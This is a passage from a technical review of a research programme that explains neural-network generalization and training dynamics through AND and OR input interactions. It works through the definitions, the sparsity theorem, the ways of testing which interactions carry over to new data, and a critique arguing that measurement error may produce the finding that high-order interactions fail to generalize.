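# Interaction complexity as an account of generalization and training dynamics in neural networks

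## Interactions between inputs and how their complexity is measured

Generalization is a model's ability to perform well on data it was not trained on. Classical learning theory ties good generalization to limited capacity, because a model that can fit any data could fit its training data without learning patterns that hold for new data. Deep neural networks are puzzling because they have enough capacity to memorize their training data, yet they still generalize well.

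In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of Inception, an image classifier, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which are divided into ten classes. The network had about 1.65 million parameters. With the true labels, it classified every training image correctly and got 86% to 89% of the test images right, depending on how the training was regularized. When they replaced all the labels with random ones and trained again, the network still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but its test accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance. The network's size and training accuracy were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference in test accuracy.

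A decade later, Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, still call this a central puzzle. They trained sets of twenty networks from different random starting points. Networks that learned true labels made similar predictions on unseen images, while networks that learned the same random labels agreed on the images they had memorized but disagreed on others, with growing confidence. Two networks with perfect training accuracy can therefore have learned very different kinds of function, so explaining the puzzle requires examining the function itself.

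Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University tries to explain generalization and training dynamics by analyzing a network's output one input at a time. The group holds that a trained network's output on any given input is close to a sum of contributions from a small number of sets of input parts that act together. Contributions that involve few parts tend to carry over to new data, and those that involve many parts tend not to. Training first removes the random contributions present in an untrained network and builds up contributions that involve few parts. It then adds contributions that involve more and more parts, and overfitting begins soon after this second phase starts.

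### Losses and the loss gap

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. For classifiers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The training loss is the average over the training examples, and the test loss is the average over examples held back from training. The loss gap is the test loss minus the training loss. A network overfits when it lowers its training loss by learning patterns that hold only in the training set, which widens the gap.

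In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the gap between training and test loss to divide the training of a deep neural network (DNN) into two phases. The gap stays near zero in the normal learning phase, and the overfitting phase starts when it suddenly begins to grow. Many practitioners use a later sign of overfitting, the point at which test loss starts to rise. This sign comes later because the gap can widen while test loss is still falling, as long as training loss falls faster. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) report in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* that test accuracy keeps rising after the point they mark as the start of overfitting, because the network is then learning both useful and useless features.

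### Masking an input

The group divides an input into n input variables, which may be words in a sentence, patches of an image or clusters of points in a three-dimensional scan. Masking a variable means replacing it with a fixed baseline value that stands for its absence. Since each variable can be present or masked, one input has 2^n masked versions. The group runs the network on all of them, so ten variables require 1,024 runs. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* that computing a full set of interactions takes 35 to 40 seconds per input. Each additional variable doubles the number of runs, which explains why experiments in this literature mostly use no more than about ten variables.

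No value perfectly represents a missing input, and the papers use different replacements. For images, Cheng and colleagues use the average colour over all pixels of all images, while Ren and colleagues mask a patch by setting the matching region of an early layer's output to zero. *Technical Report* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses each variable's average across samples. For text, a special mask token replaces the missing word, and a missing cluster of points is collapsed to its own centre.

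The ten variables also rarely cover the whole input. In their image experiments, Ren and colleagues divide the layer's output into an 8-by-8 grid and draw ten patches at random from the central 36. The other 54 patches stay visible even in a "fully masked" image, and an interaction among all ten variables involves only ten of the 64 patches.

The last step is to reduce the network's output to one number, v. The usual choice is the log-odds of the correct class, v = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that class. Log-odds are 0 at p = 0.5, about 2.2 at p = 0.9 and about 4.6 at p = 0.99. Unlike probabilities, they have no upper limit, so contributions can add up freely. For a language model, p is the probability of the next word or word fragment. Below, v(T) is the output when only the variables in the set T are present, and v(∅) is the output when all n variables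 are masked.

### AND interactions and OR interactions

An AND interaction is an effect on the output that appears only when every variable in a set S is present. Its size is

I_and(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T), summed over all subsets T of S, including the empty set and S itself,

where |S| is the number of variables in S. The economist John Harsanyi introduced this quantity in 1963 for cooperative games, as the dividend of a coalition: what its members gain together beyond what the smaller groups among them already gain. The alternating signs subtract those smaller groups without subtracting anything twice.

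Suppose a network that classifies film reviews gives the four outputs below for the phrase "not good", where v is the log-odds that the review is positive.

| Words present | Output v | Effect of that set of words |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | (starting point) |
| not | −1 | −1 − 0 = −1 |
| good | 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| not, good | −3 | −3 − (−1) − 2 + 0 = −4 |

The effects are −1, 2 and −4, and they sum to −3, the output for the full phrase. If the two words acted separately, the output would be 1, so the remaining −4 is the effect of the pair. The same subtraction works for larger sets, where the effect of S together with one more variable is the effect of S when that variable is present minus the effect of S when it is masked. Zhang and Lin's two-phase paper gives the example "raining cats and dogs". Together the four words push a language model towards the meaning of heavy rain, and masking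 any one of them removes the push.

An OR interaction is an effect that appears when at least one variable in S is present. In "the movie is disappointing and uninspiring", either adjective is enough to signal a bad review. With N for the full set of variables, the formula is

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(N without T), summed over the same subsets T of S.

This is the AND formula with "present" and "masked" exchanged and the sign reversed. Suppose that either adjective alone, or both together, lowers v from 0 to −2. A single OR interaction of −2 accounts for all three cases. AND interactions can also account for them, but it takes three, with −2 for each adjective and +2 for the pair to correct the double counting.

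### Dividing the output between the two kinds

Since the same outputs can take either form, the method needs a rule for sharing them out. It writes v(T) as v_and(T) + v_or(T), with

v_and(T) = ½v(T) + γ_T and v_or(T) = ½v(T) − γ_T,

where γ_T is a free number, one for each masked version of the input. AND interactions come from v_and and OR interactions from v_or. An optimizer then picks the γ values that make the sum of the absolute values of all the effects as small as possible. Statisticians know this penalty from LASSO regression, where it favours solutions with few nonzero terms. For the two adjectives the single OR interaction costs 2 and the AND version costs 6, so the optimizer chooses OR.

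Two different sets of interactions describe "not good" equally well. The absolute values of its AND effects sum to 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. But an effect of −3 for "not", none for "good", an AND interaction of −2 and an OR interaction of +2 reproduce the same four outputs, with the same number of nonzero terms and the same sum of 7. The method cannot settle whether this imaginary network contains an OR relation between the two words. The group now qualifies its claim. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, accept that AND and OR interactions are not the only possible representation of what a network computes, and describe their method as a projection onto the space of interactions.

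### Order, salience and strength

The order of an interaction is the number of input variables in it, so it depends on how the experimenter divided the input into variables. In the example, "not" has order 1, "not good" has order 2, and "raining cats and dogs" has order 4. The group's whole account relies on order as the measure of complexity, with low-order interactions treated as simple and high-order ones as complex. The number of possible interactions also varies with order. For example, ten variables give 10 sets of order 1, 45 of order 2, 252 of order 5, and 1 of order 10.

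The choice of vocabulary also affects the profile over orders, even when the network is the same. When OR interactions are available, the two adjectives have a single effect of size 2 at order 2. With AND interactions alone, the same outputs yield effects totalling 4 at order 1 and 2 at order 2.

Most effects are close to zero, so the group keeps only salient interactions, those whose absolute effect exceeds a threshold. The threshold is a convention and has varied between papers. Ren and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, set it at 3% of the average difference between the output on the full input and on the fully masked one. Cheng and colleagues use 2% of a similar quantity. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, used 5% of the largest effect in the same sample, so their threshold depends on a single interaction.

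The strength of an order is the sum of the absolute effects of all salient interactions of that order. Because a network's raw outputs grow during training, Ren and colleagues divide each order's strength by the average across orders to compare different points in training. Their plots therefore show relative strength. If a bar shrinks from one epoch (one pass through the training data) to the next, interactions of that order may have weakened, or those of other orders may only have grown faster.

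### Universal matching is an identity

The group emphasizes a result that it calls universal matching. For each of the 2^n masked versions of the input, the network's output exactly equals the sum of v(∅), the effects of all AND interactions whose variables are all present, and the effects of all OR interactions with at least one variable present. He and colleagues conclude that one can regard AND and OR interactions as the network's primitive inference patterns.

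The proof for AND interactions starts by summing I_and(T) over all subsets T of S, including the empty set, and collecting the terms that contain a particular output v(L). Each set T that contains L and is contained in S contributes v(L) once, with sign (−1)^(|T|−|L|). If L is a proper subset of S, half of these terms are positive and half are negative, so they cancel. The only remaining term is v(S), which is therefore the value of the sum.

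This argument works for any function with 2^n values, including a table of random numbers. The formula turns the 2^n outputs into 2^n effects, and summing the effects recovers the outputs. Adding OR interactions gives nearly twice as many unknowns as outputs, so there are infinitely many exact solutions. An exact match is therefore no evidence that the network uses these interactions to compute its output.

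The same caution applies to the next claim by He and colleagues, that the generalization power of interactions determines that of the entire network. In one sense this must be true, because the interactions found on a test input add up to the network's output on that input. It becomes an empirical claim only when one compares the interactions on training data with those on test data. He and colleagues report that high-order interactions carry over to test data less well.

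Sparsity, the finding that a few interactions account for nearly all of a network's output, could have turned out otherwise. Reproducing 1,024 random outputs exactly would in general take about a thousand nonzero effects, even with both kinds of interaction available. Trained networks need far fewer. Li and Zhang found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per sample. Xu Cheng and colleagues, in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024), counted an average of 21.8 for images of handwritten digits and 45.6 for CIFAR-10 images. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) reports about 50.

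Zhang, Ren and Lou ran the widest check, testing image classifiers, a classifier of three-dimensional scans and language models with up to 14 billion parameters. The average count per sample ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models, out of roughly 2,000 possible effects for the images and texts. The sum of only the 100 largest effects accounted for 99.7% of the variance in the outputs on masked inputs.

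This sparsity is real, but it shows only that a trained network responds to masking in a simple way. Ten variables have 55 possible interactions of orders 1 and 2 combined, so a function that mostly adds up separate contributions, with some pairwise corrections, would produce counts in the observed range. The sparsity does not show that anything inside the network corresponds to the individual interactions, and Ren and colleagues say that a network need not contain an explicit neuron that models an AND relation.

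### The sparsity theorem

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, set out to prove that sparsity follows from ordinary properties of a well-trained classifier. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024, and most later work by the group cites it as a foundation. Its theorem concerns AND interactions. Let ū(m) be the average of v(T) − v(∅) over all masked inputs with exactly m variables present. The theorem needs three conditions:

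- No interactions exist above some order M, where M is smaller than n.
- The average output rises, or at least never falls, as more variables are present: ū(m′) ≤ ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.
- The average output does not collapse under masking: ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m, for some positive constant p.

The role of p is clearest in a comparison between one visible variable and all n. The limit on collapse then becomes ū(n) ≤ n^p · ū(1), so the output on the full input is at most n^p times the average output from a single variable. Each ū(m) is also a weighted sum of the net effects at each order, because a set of k variables is fully present in a known fraction of the masked inputs. Limits on the averages therefore limit the net effect at each order, which grows no faster than n^(p+δ), where δ is a correction term. Dividing the limit on total effect by the salience threshold τ gives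 a limit on the number of salient interactions.

The averages constrain net effects, in which positive and negative interactions cancel, but counting interactions requires gross effects, which add up their absolute values. The theorem therefore divides by η, the ratio of the net effect to the gross effect at each order. In "not good", the order-1 effects are −1 and 2, so the net is 1, the gross is 3 and η is one third. If the effects at some order cancel almost completely, the limit becomes very loose. In 2026, Zhang, Ren and Lou measured a version of this ratio over all orders together and found averages of 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image classifiers, so cancellation is substantial but far from complete.

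Ren and Gao's paper compares the theorem with counts from three language models on 1,000 sentences, with ten words per sentence as input variables.

| Model | Sentences on which the average output rises steadily | Salient interactions per sentence | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 28.7 | 197.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 50.5 | 293.2 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30.1 | 184.2 |

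The counts are about a sixth of the limit, which is itself well under the 1,024 possible interactions. The theorem does not apply to sentences where the average output did not rise steadily. The counts for those sentences were higher (43 to 80) but still low, so something other than the theorem must explain the sparsity there.

The cap on order deserves the most scrutiny. A fixed cap alone limits the number of possible interactions to growth on the order of n^M, and the other conditions lower the exponent. In the test above, Ren and Gao's team set M to 9 with ten variables, so the cap ruled out only one interaction. This makes the assumption nearly harmless in practice, but it also means that the experiment hardly tests it. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) restates the cap and defends it by arguing that extremely high-order interactions usually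 represent overfitted patterns, which a well-trained network is unlikely to learn. The wider account is meant to establish this link between high order and overfitting, so a theorem that assumes the link cannot count as support for it.

Papers that cite the theorem also disagree about the exponent. Ren and Gao's team measured p at around 0.9 to 1.5. Later papers give ranges for the exponent in the limit itself: 0.9 to 1.2 in Zhang and Lin's two-phase paper and in He and colleagues, 1.5 to 2 in Cheng and colleagues, and 1.9 to 2.2 in the 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues. For ten variables, constants aside, an exponent of 0.9 gives about 8 and an exponent of 2.2 gives about 158. Growth is polynomial for all of these exponents, so it is still much slower than 2^n when n is large. With as few variables as the experiments use, the theorem constrains the actual number very little.

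Xu Cheng and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had proved sparsity for AND and OR interactions used together. Ren and colleagues reply that the proof for AND interactions also applies to OR interactions, because an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the masked and present states exchanged. This requires the proof's conditions to hold for the fitted parts v_and and v_or, with the states exchanged for v_or. Showing that they hold for v is not enough.

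Zhang and colleagues drop the cap in the 2026 paper. They still require the average output to rise, and they also require it to be smooth, meaning that the gain from one more visible variable may change by at most C/n from one step to the next, for some constant C. They then draw 10,000 random sequences of average outputs that meet both requirements and compute a limit for each. They report the 95th percentile of these limits, which describes typical sequences. This is weaker than a limit that holds for all of them, but it no longer assumes that the interactions excluded by the cap are absent.

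Ren and Gao's paper also lists cases in which sparsity fails. These include random noise in the output, periodic functions of the input, and any task whose answer depends on every variable at once, such as whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones. Another is an OR relation among many patches, any one of which is enough to recognize the sky. It breaks up into many AND interactions, which is a good reason to include OR interactions as well.

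### Why noise inflates high orders

Suppose that each output v(T) has an independent random error with variance s. An AND interaction of order k is a sum of 2^k outputs, one for each subset of its variables, each with a coefficient of +1 or −1. The variances of independent errors add regardless of these signs, so the error in the interaction has variance 2^k · s. This variance grows from 2s at order 1 to 1,024s at order 10. Ren and colleagues prove this formula as a lemma in the 2024 paper and base their derivation of the phases of training on it.

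Output errors therefore make high-order interactions harder to measure. Suppose the typical error in an output is 1% of the difference between the outputs on the full and fully masked inputs. The typical error in an interaction grows with the square root of the variance, so it is 1.4% of that difference at order 1, 4% at order 4 and 32% at order 10. With a salience threshold of 3%, an output error that would go unnoticed at order 1 can look like a salient interaction at order 4 and above.

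The group corrects for this. Besides adjusting the γ values, the optimizer may shift each output by up to 2% of the same difference if that makes the effects smaller, and the 2026 paper builds an equivalent tolerance into the fit. This correction can change high-order effects far more than low-order ones. Shifts of 2% can change an order-1 effect by at most 4% of the difference. At order 10 they could in principle add up to about twenty times the difference, though they will seldom come close because the optimizer has to suit all interactions at once. Reported strength at high orders therefore reflects the correction as well as the network.

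The factor of 2^k also depends on the errors being independent. They are probably not independent, because two masked inputs that differ in one patch pass through the same weights and produce related outputs. The alternating sum cancels any error that two such outputs share. An error common to all the outputs disappears at every order, and one that changes gradually from one masked input to the next has little effect at high orders.

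## What it means for an interaction to generalize

The group's explanation of overfitting requires a way to tell which interactions carry over to new data. Ren and colleagues informally call an interaction generalizable if a network often uses it on training inputs and it also appears often on test inputs. The group measures this in two ways. One compares the average effects of interactions on training and test data at each order. The other trains a second network on the test data and checks whether that network has the same interaction. Both methods find that high-order interactions carry over less well, but both would also give high-order interactions a lower score if they were only measured less precisely.

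### Average effects on training and test data

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, introduced the first method. They take the inputs of one category, such as all images of the digit 3, and average the effect of each set of variables over the training inputs. They do the same for the test inputs. For order m, this gives two lists with one entry for every set of m variables. They split each entry into a positive and a negative part, so that −1 becomes 0 in the positive part and 1 in the negative part. The similarity of the two lists is then

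Sim = Σ min(a, b) / Σ max(a, b),

where a and b are matching entries of the split training and test lists, and the sums run over all entries. This is a form of the Jaccard similarity, a standard measure of overlap. It is 1 when the lists are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Suppose an order has only three sets of variables:

| Set | Training average | Test average | Contribution to Σ min | Contribution to Σ max |
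|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| B | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

The similarity is 2.5 / 4.0, or about 0.63. Set C adds nothing to the overlap because its effect changes sign.

An equivalent formula is (A − D) / (A + D), where A is the sum of all absolute values in both lists and D is the sum of the absolute differences between them. This form shows how random error affects the score. Two long lists of unrelated random numbers, drawn from the same bell curve around zero, have a similarity of about 0.17, so a score that low is not evidence of agreement. If the true averages on training and test data are identical and follow such a bell curve, but each measured average contains an independent error with the same spread as the true values, the similarity is only one third. A low score can therefore mean either that the effects differ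 or that they are the same but measured with large errors.

Cheng and colleagues use the same formula but put AND and OR interactions into one list. In either version, averaging loses some information about individual inputs. For example, an interaction that adds 2 to the output on half the training images and subtracts 2 on the other half has an average of zero, although it changes the output on every image.

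Averaging also relies on a variable meaning the same thing in every input. This is true of census data, where each variable is a column in a table. In photographs, a variable is a position in a grid, and the three patches that show a bird's beak in one picture may show sky in the next. Averaging can then cancel interactions that are real and useful. The problem is probably worse for higher-order interactions, because a larger set of positions is less likely to show the same combination twice.

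One remedy is to define the variables by content. In the 2026 overview, Zhang and colleagues marked nine parts of the face, such as the nose and the left eye, in 50 photographs of people with glasses. They then listed the 100 interactions most often salient across the photographs, which covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in an average photograph. For 100 three-dimensional point clouds of motorbikes, also divided into nine parts, a list of the same length covered 68.7%. Nine variables allow 1,022 AND and OR interactions, so inputs of the same category share many of their salient ones. But this experiment did not compare training data with test data.

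### Matching interactions in a second network

He and colleagues proposed the second method in May 2025. They train a baseline network on the test set, run it on the same input as the network under study, and compute the interactions of both. A salient interaction S is generalizable if

|I_base(S)| > τ and I(S) · I_base(S) > 0,

where I(S) is its effect in the network under study, I_base(S) is its effect in the baseline network and τ is the salience threshold. In other words, the baseline network must have the same salient interaction with the same sign. If "not good" has an effect of −4 in a film-review classifier and the threshold is 0.3, a baseline effect of −3 counts as a match. Baseline effects of +1 and −0.2 do not.

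Because both networks receive the same input, a patch does not need to show the same thing in every image. The method can also be used to determine whether each individual interaction generalizes. He et al. adopted it partly to save computation, since the first approach would require searching many test sentences for each combination of words.

A match depends on what the baseline network happens to learn. The 2026 overview treats every interaction in a baseline network as a pattern that holds for test data, but the network can also memorize its own training examples. Matching offers some protection, because two networks that memorize different examples are unlikely to learn the same interaction by chance. The greater danger is that a single baseline network may fail to learn a pattern that is present in the test data, especially since test sets are often much smaller than training sets.

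He and colleagues therefore consider using several baseline networks. With more of them, fewer real patterns are missed, but it is unclear whether an interaction that appears in only one of many baseline networks should count as generalizable. In their experiments on this question, an interaction counts if it matches any of the k baseline networks, so adding networks can only raise the number of generalizable interactions. Suppose each baseline network independently has a 60% chance of learning a certain real pattern and a 5% chance of matching a certain accidental one. With ten networks, the chances of at least one match rise to over 99.9% and about 40%, respectively. He and colleagues accept that no clear boundary separates generalizable interactions from the rest.

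The salience threshold can also make an interaction fail the test when its strength is nearly equal in the two networks. For example, if the threshold is 3% of the total score, an interaction of 3.1% in one network and 2.9% in the other fails. Weak interactions fail in this way more often than strong ones, so an order whose strength is spread over many weak interactions will look less generalizable for this reason alone.

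Several combinations of AND and OR interactions can describe the same outputs equally well, so two networks that behave identically could receive different descriptions. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* therefore fits the descriptions of both networks together, with a penalty that favours shared interactions. An effect of 2 on the same set in both networks adds 2 to the penalty, while effects of 2 on different sets add 4. The joint fit makes the comparison more stable but also pushes the two descriptions towards agreement, so the share of matching interactions depends partly on the fitting method.

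### Results from average effects

Zhou and colleagues measured the similarity of average effects for five networks and found that low-order interactions usually had more similar averages on training and test data than high-order ones. They computed only AND interactions and averaged the similarity over categories. Two of the networks were simple seven-layer networks with 100 neurons per layer, one trained on census data and the other on data about television news. The other three were the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-20, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits.

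In the 2024 paper on two-phase dynamics, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with AND and OR interactions on four image datasets. They used LeNet on MNIST, VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, and VGG-13 on both CUB200-2011 (bird photographs) and Tiny-ImageNet (small images in 200 categories). They used only the first ten categories of each dataset to save computation. The similarity kept falling as the order rose.

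Both papers plot these results as curves but do not compare them with the similarity that random error alone would produce. The right-hand end of each curve is also based on very little data. Ten variables form only one set of order 10, so in each category the similarity at that order compares one average AND effect on training data with one on test data, plus one pair of OR effects where the method includes them.

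To look for a reason, Zhou and colleagues applied adversarial perturbations, small input changes calculated to mislead a network, and counted how many salient interactions switched sign. The share that switched rose with the order of the interaction in AlexNet and VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10 and in the two seven-layer networks. An interaction that supports a category on one image and opposes it on a nearly identical one is an unreliable guide to that category. However, ordinary test images differ from training images in other ways, which are not designed to mislead the network.

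They also derived how random changes affect interactions. Suppose that masking moves each variable by a distance α, and that each variable receives a random change ε with standard deviation δ. The derivation writes the network's output as a Taylor series, a sum of products of powers of the variables, centred on the masked input. An interaction of order k is then a weighted sum of the products that contain exactly its k variables. In the simplest of these products, after rescaling, each variable contributes a factor of 1 + ε/α or 1 − ε/α. The product has a mean of 1 and a variance of

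(1 + δ²/α²)^k − 1.

When δ equals α, the variance is 1 at order 1 and 1,023 at order 10. When δ is a tenth of α, the variance rises from 0.01 to about 0.105 over the same orders, nearly in proportion to the order. The exponential growth that Zhou and colleagues emphasize therefore matters mainly when the changes are large compared with the effect of masking. However, they found roughly exponential growth when they measured trained networks with random changes to the input.

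This derivation gives a reason why high-order effects would vary between inputs, including between training and test inputs. But it applies to any smooth function, whether or not a network learned it by overfitting. A network that had learned exactly the right rule would show the same instability if the rule contained high-order terms.

### The mislabelled-image test

Zhang and colleagues also tested the link between order and overfitting by mislabelling a few training images. They trained networks, including LeNet, VGG-11 and VGG-13, on the altered data and compared the interactions on 100 mislabelled images with those on 100 ordinary ones. The networks used interactions of much higher order on the mislabelled images.

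This has a plausible explanation. A network can recognize an ordinary 7 from a few strokes that most sevens share. To call one particular 7 a 1 while still classifying similar sevens correctly, it has to respond to a combination of features that sets that image apart, which may well involve many patches. Since no general pattern supports the wrong label, the test gives fairly direct evidence that networks use high-order interactions to memorize. The reverse claim, that high-order interactions are mostly memorization, needs separate evidence. Zhou and colleagues found, in a related result for whole networks, that training with a larger share of wrong labels produced stronger high-order interactions.

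The choice of images weakens the comparison. Zhang and colleagues first trained a network on the correct labels, picked the images on which it was least confident, and changed each label to the network's second choice. These images were therefore already unusual, and a network might have needed higher-order interactions to classify them correctly too. A comparison with the same images under their correct labels would show whether the higher orders come from the wrong labels or from the images themselves.

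The number of mislabelled images is also uncertain. The main text gives their share as 0.17%, which would be about 100 of MNIST's 60,000 training images. The appendix describes 100 in each of the ten categories, which would be about 1.7%.

### Results from matched networks

He et al. say that earlier studies could only compare the distributions of interactions in training and test data, and had no efficient way to judge each interaction separately. They studied VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on Tiny-ImageNet, and VGG-16 on the bird photographs. They also studied two sizes of BERT, Qwen3-1.7B, and a fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. They report that high-order interactions matched the baseline network less often than low-order ones, but say that this finding is based only on experiments and that they have no theoretical explanation for it.

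The first version of their report shows these results in charts, without percentages. It also states that they had not evaluated any model with more than a billion parameters, although Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.1-8B are both larger. If the fine-tuned network under study and the baseline network start from the same pretrained model, they may share interactions that neither learned from the film reviews. Matches between them would then overstate how well the patterns learned in fine-tuning generalize.

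The 2026 overview by Zhang and colleagues gives figures for one architecture, VGG-16. They split the Tiny-ImageNet training set into two equal halves and trained the network under study on one half and the baseline network on the other. For each order, they measured the share of the total salient effect that came from matched interactions. After 256 epochs, this share was above 70% at order 1 and 32.75% at order 6. Positive effects, which support the correct class, matched more often than negative ones (42.7% versus 31.6%).

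The order-6 figure supports the direction of the claim but also limits it. About a third of the measured effect at order 6 carried over to a network trained on different images. An interaction among six of ten variables counts as high-order in this literature, so treating every high-order interaction as overfitted would discard a substantial part of the effect that both networks share.

*How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (September 2026) reports a much sharper divide. Across four language models and eight image classifiers, including vision transformers, nearly all generalizable interactions had orders 1 to 3, and almost no interactions of order 4 or above were generalizable.

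These results come from a looser test, because training a large model from scratch on test data is impractical and it is often impossible to find out what data a published model was trained on. The test instead compares each network with another that was trained independently. It pairs ResNet-56 with VGG-19, the larger ResNets with a vision transformer, and Qwen-2.5-7B with a Llama model fine-tuned by DeepSeek. An interaction counts as "generalizable" here if the other model, which usually has a different architecture, has it too.

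Differences in architecture may explain the disagreement with the overview about orders 4 and above. Two copies of VGG-16 divide and process an image in the same way, while a ResNet and a vision transformer can process it differently and still reach the same answer. An interaction in one can then have no match in the other because their architectures differ, even if it works equally well on new data.

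ResNet-56 and VGG-19 were both trained on CIFAR-10, so a difference between training and test data cannot explain why their high-order interactions differ. The overview reports a similar pattern between Qwen2.5-7B and the DeepSeek version of Llama, and between Phi-4 and a DeepSeek version of Qwen. Sharing was highest at orders 1 and 2, and the overview draws no firm conclusions about orders 8 to 10 because those interactions were so rare. High-order interactions seem to vary between any two networks. Each network may be overfitting in its own way, but the mismatch alone does not prove it.

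Researchers could separate these possibilities by training two networks with the same architecture on the same data from different random starting points, then measuring the share of interactions that match at each order. If only a third of order-6 interactions matched, the 32.75% in the overview would reflect ordinary variation between networks. If many more matched, the difference between the two rates would measure how much fails to carry over to new data.

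### How measurement error could produce the same pattern

Two networks that had learned exactly the same patterns could still appear to disagree at high orders, because independent errors in the outputs give an interaction a variance that doubles with each additional variable. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, so these errors are not random noise but small irregularities in its outputs on masked inputs. Masked images look unlike the images it was trained on, and another network will have different irregularities. These irregularities can disturb the interactions even when they are far too small to affect accuracy.

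The table gives the expected number of false salient interactions among AND interactions calculated directly from a network's outputs, for ten variables and the 3% salience threshold that Ren and colleagues used. The calculation assumes that the network has no real interactions beyond order 1, and that each output contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2% of the total score, which is the difference between the outputs on the full and fully masked inputs.

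| Order | Number of sets | Typical error in an effect | Chance that error alone exceeds 3% | Expected false salient interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.28% | practically zero | 0 |
| 4 | 210 | 0.8% | 0.02% | 0.04 |
| 5 | 252 | 1.1% | 0.8% | 2 |
| 6 | 210 | 1.6% | 6% | 13 |
| 7 | 120 | 2.3% | 18% | 22 |
| 8 | 45 | 3.2% | 35% | 16 |
| 9 | 10 | 4.5% | 51% | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 6.4% | 64% | 0.6 |

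The total is about 58, within the range of salient interactions per input that the group reports for real networks. Almost all of the false ones have order 6 or above. They would rarely match a second network's interactions, because its errors are different. At order 6, a false interaction has a 6% chance of being salient in the second network and a 3% chance of being salient with the same sign.

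Errors of this kind can produce percentages like the published ones. Suppose a network has six real interactions of order 6, all well above the threshold and all present in the baseline network. Adding the 13 false ones gives a match rate of about one third by count. The overview measured shares of effect, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a result near its 32.75% could arise even if every real interaction generalized.

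Other findings also look like what error would produce. Zhou and colleagues, who calculated AND interactions directly from the raw outputs, found more salient interactions at medium orders than at low or high ones. In the pruning paper, about half of the high-order interactions have positive effects and half negative, as expected from errors centred on zero. The lower match rate for negative effects in the overview is also consistent with error. If real interactions mostly support the correct class while errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, errors make up a larger part of the negative effects than of the positive ones.

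The same ambiguity affects a broader hypothesis by Cheng and colleagues that generalizable interactions have a decay-shaped distribution, with most of their strength at low orders, while non-generalizable ones have a spindle-shaped distribution, concentrated at medium orders. In one test they injected non-generalizable representations into a trained network, and the interactions that appeared had a spindle-shaped distribution. They justify this design partly by arguing that non-generalizable interactions act like random noise on most training inputs. But the false interactions in the table also form a spindle, peaking at order 7, so a spindle shape does not distinguish overfitted patterns from small irregularities in a network's outputs.

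### What the noise-removal step settles

The pruning paper acknowledges that output errors distort high orders. To counter this, the group lets the optimizer correct each output by up to 2% of the total score. In the example above, the errors are typically a tenth of that limit, so the optimizer can undo all of them. Because it minimizes the sum of all absolute effects, that sum cannot end up larger than it would for error-free outputs. Small independent errors therefore cannot add much false strength after the correction, and the counts in the table do not apply to studies that use it.

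However, the curves of average similarity come from two papers whose methods do not shift the outputs, so the objection still applies to those curves. Zhou and colleagues used raw outputs, and the method Zhang and colleagues describe in the two-phase paper adjusts the division between AND and OR interactions but not the outputs. Averaging over many images reduces the errors, but high orders remain noisier than low ones.

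The correction also treats the orders unequally. With ten variables, an AND interaction of order k affects 2^(10−k) outputs, which is 512 at order 1 and only one at order 10. Suppose a network adds 3% to its score when all ten variables are present. Shifting that single output by 2% reduces the interaction to 1%, well below the threshold. To weaken an order-1 interaction by the same amount, the optimizer has to shift hundreds of outputs together, which leaves less room for other adjustments. The correction can therefore erase weak high-order interactions that are real. If it erases one from the first network but not from the second, it creates a false mismatch.

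The correction only partly removes irregularities that are larger than 2% or that follow a pattern across similar masked inputs. Because it favors the simplest description, it provides no independent basis for separating these irregularities from learned patterns. Comparing the match rates with and without the correction, and with known errors added to the outputs, would show how much of the decline at higher orders comes from the measurement.

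This objection is weaker against the mislabelled-image test, because both sets of interactions come from the same network and procedure. Errors of equal size would also strengthen the high-order interactions on ordinary images. For error to explain the difference, the network's output would have to vary more erratically when the mislabelled images are masked than when ordinary ones are. This is possible, because the researchers chose images for which an earlier network's predictions were uncertain.

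## What networks discard and learn in the course of training

In the 2024 two-phase paper, Zhang and colleagues followed networks from their random starting weights to the end of training, and they describe the same sequence for all of them:

- Before training, the interactions have a spindle-shaped distribution, with most of their strength at medium orders.
- In the removal phase, medium- and high-order interactions shrink while low-order ones grow, until almost only low-order interactions remain.
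- In the growth phase, the network learns interactions of gradually rising order. The loss gap stays small during the removal phase and begins to widen at about the time the growth phase starts.

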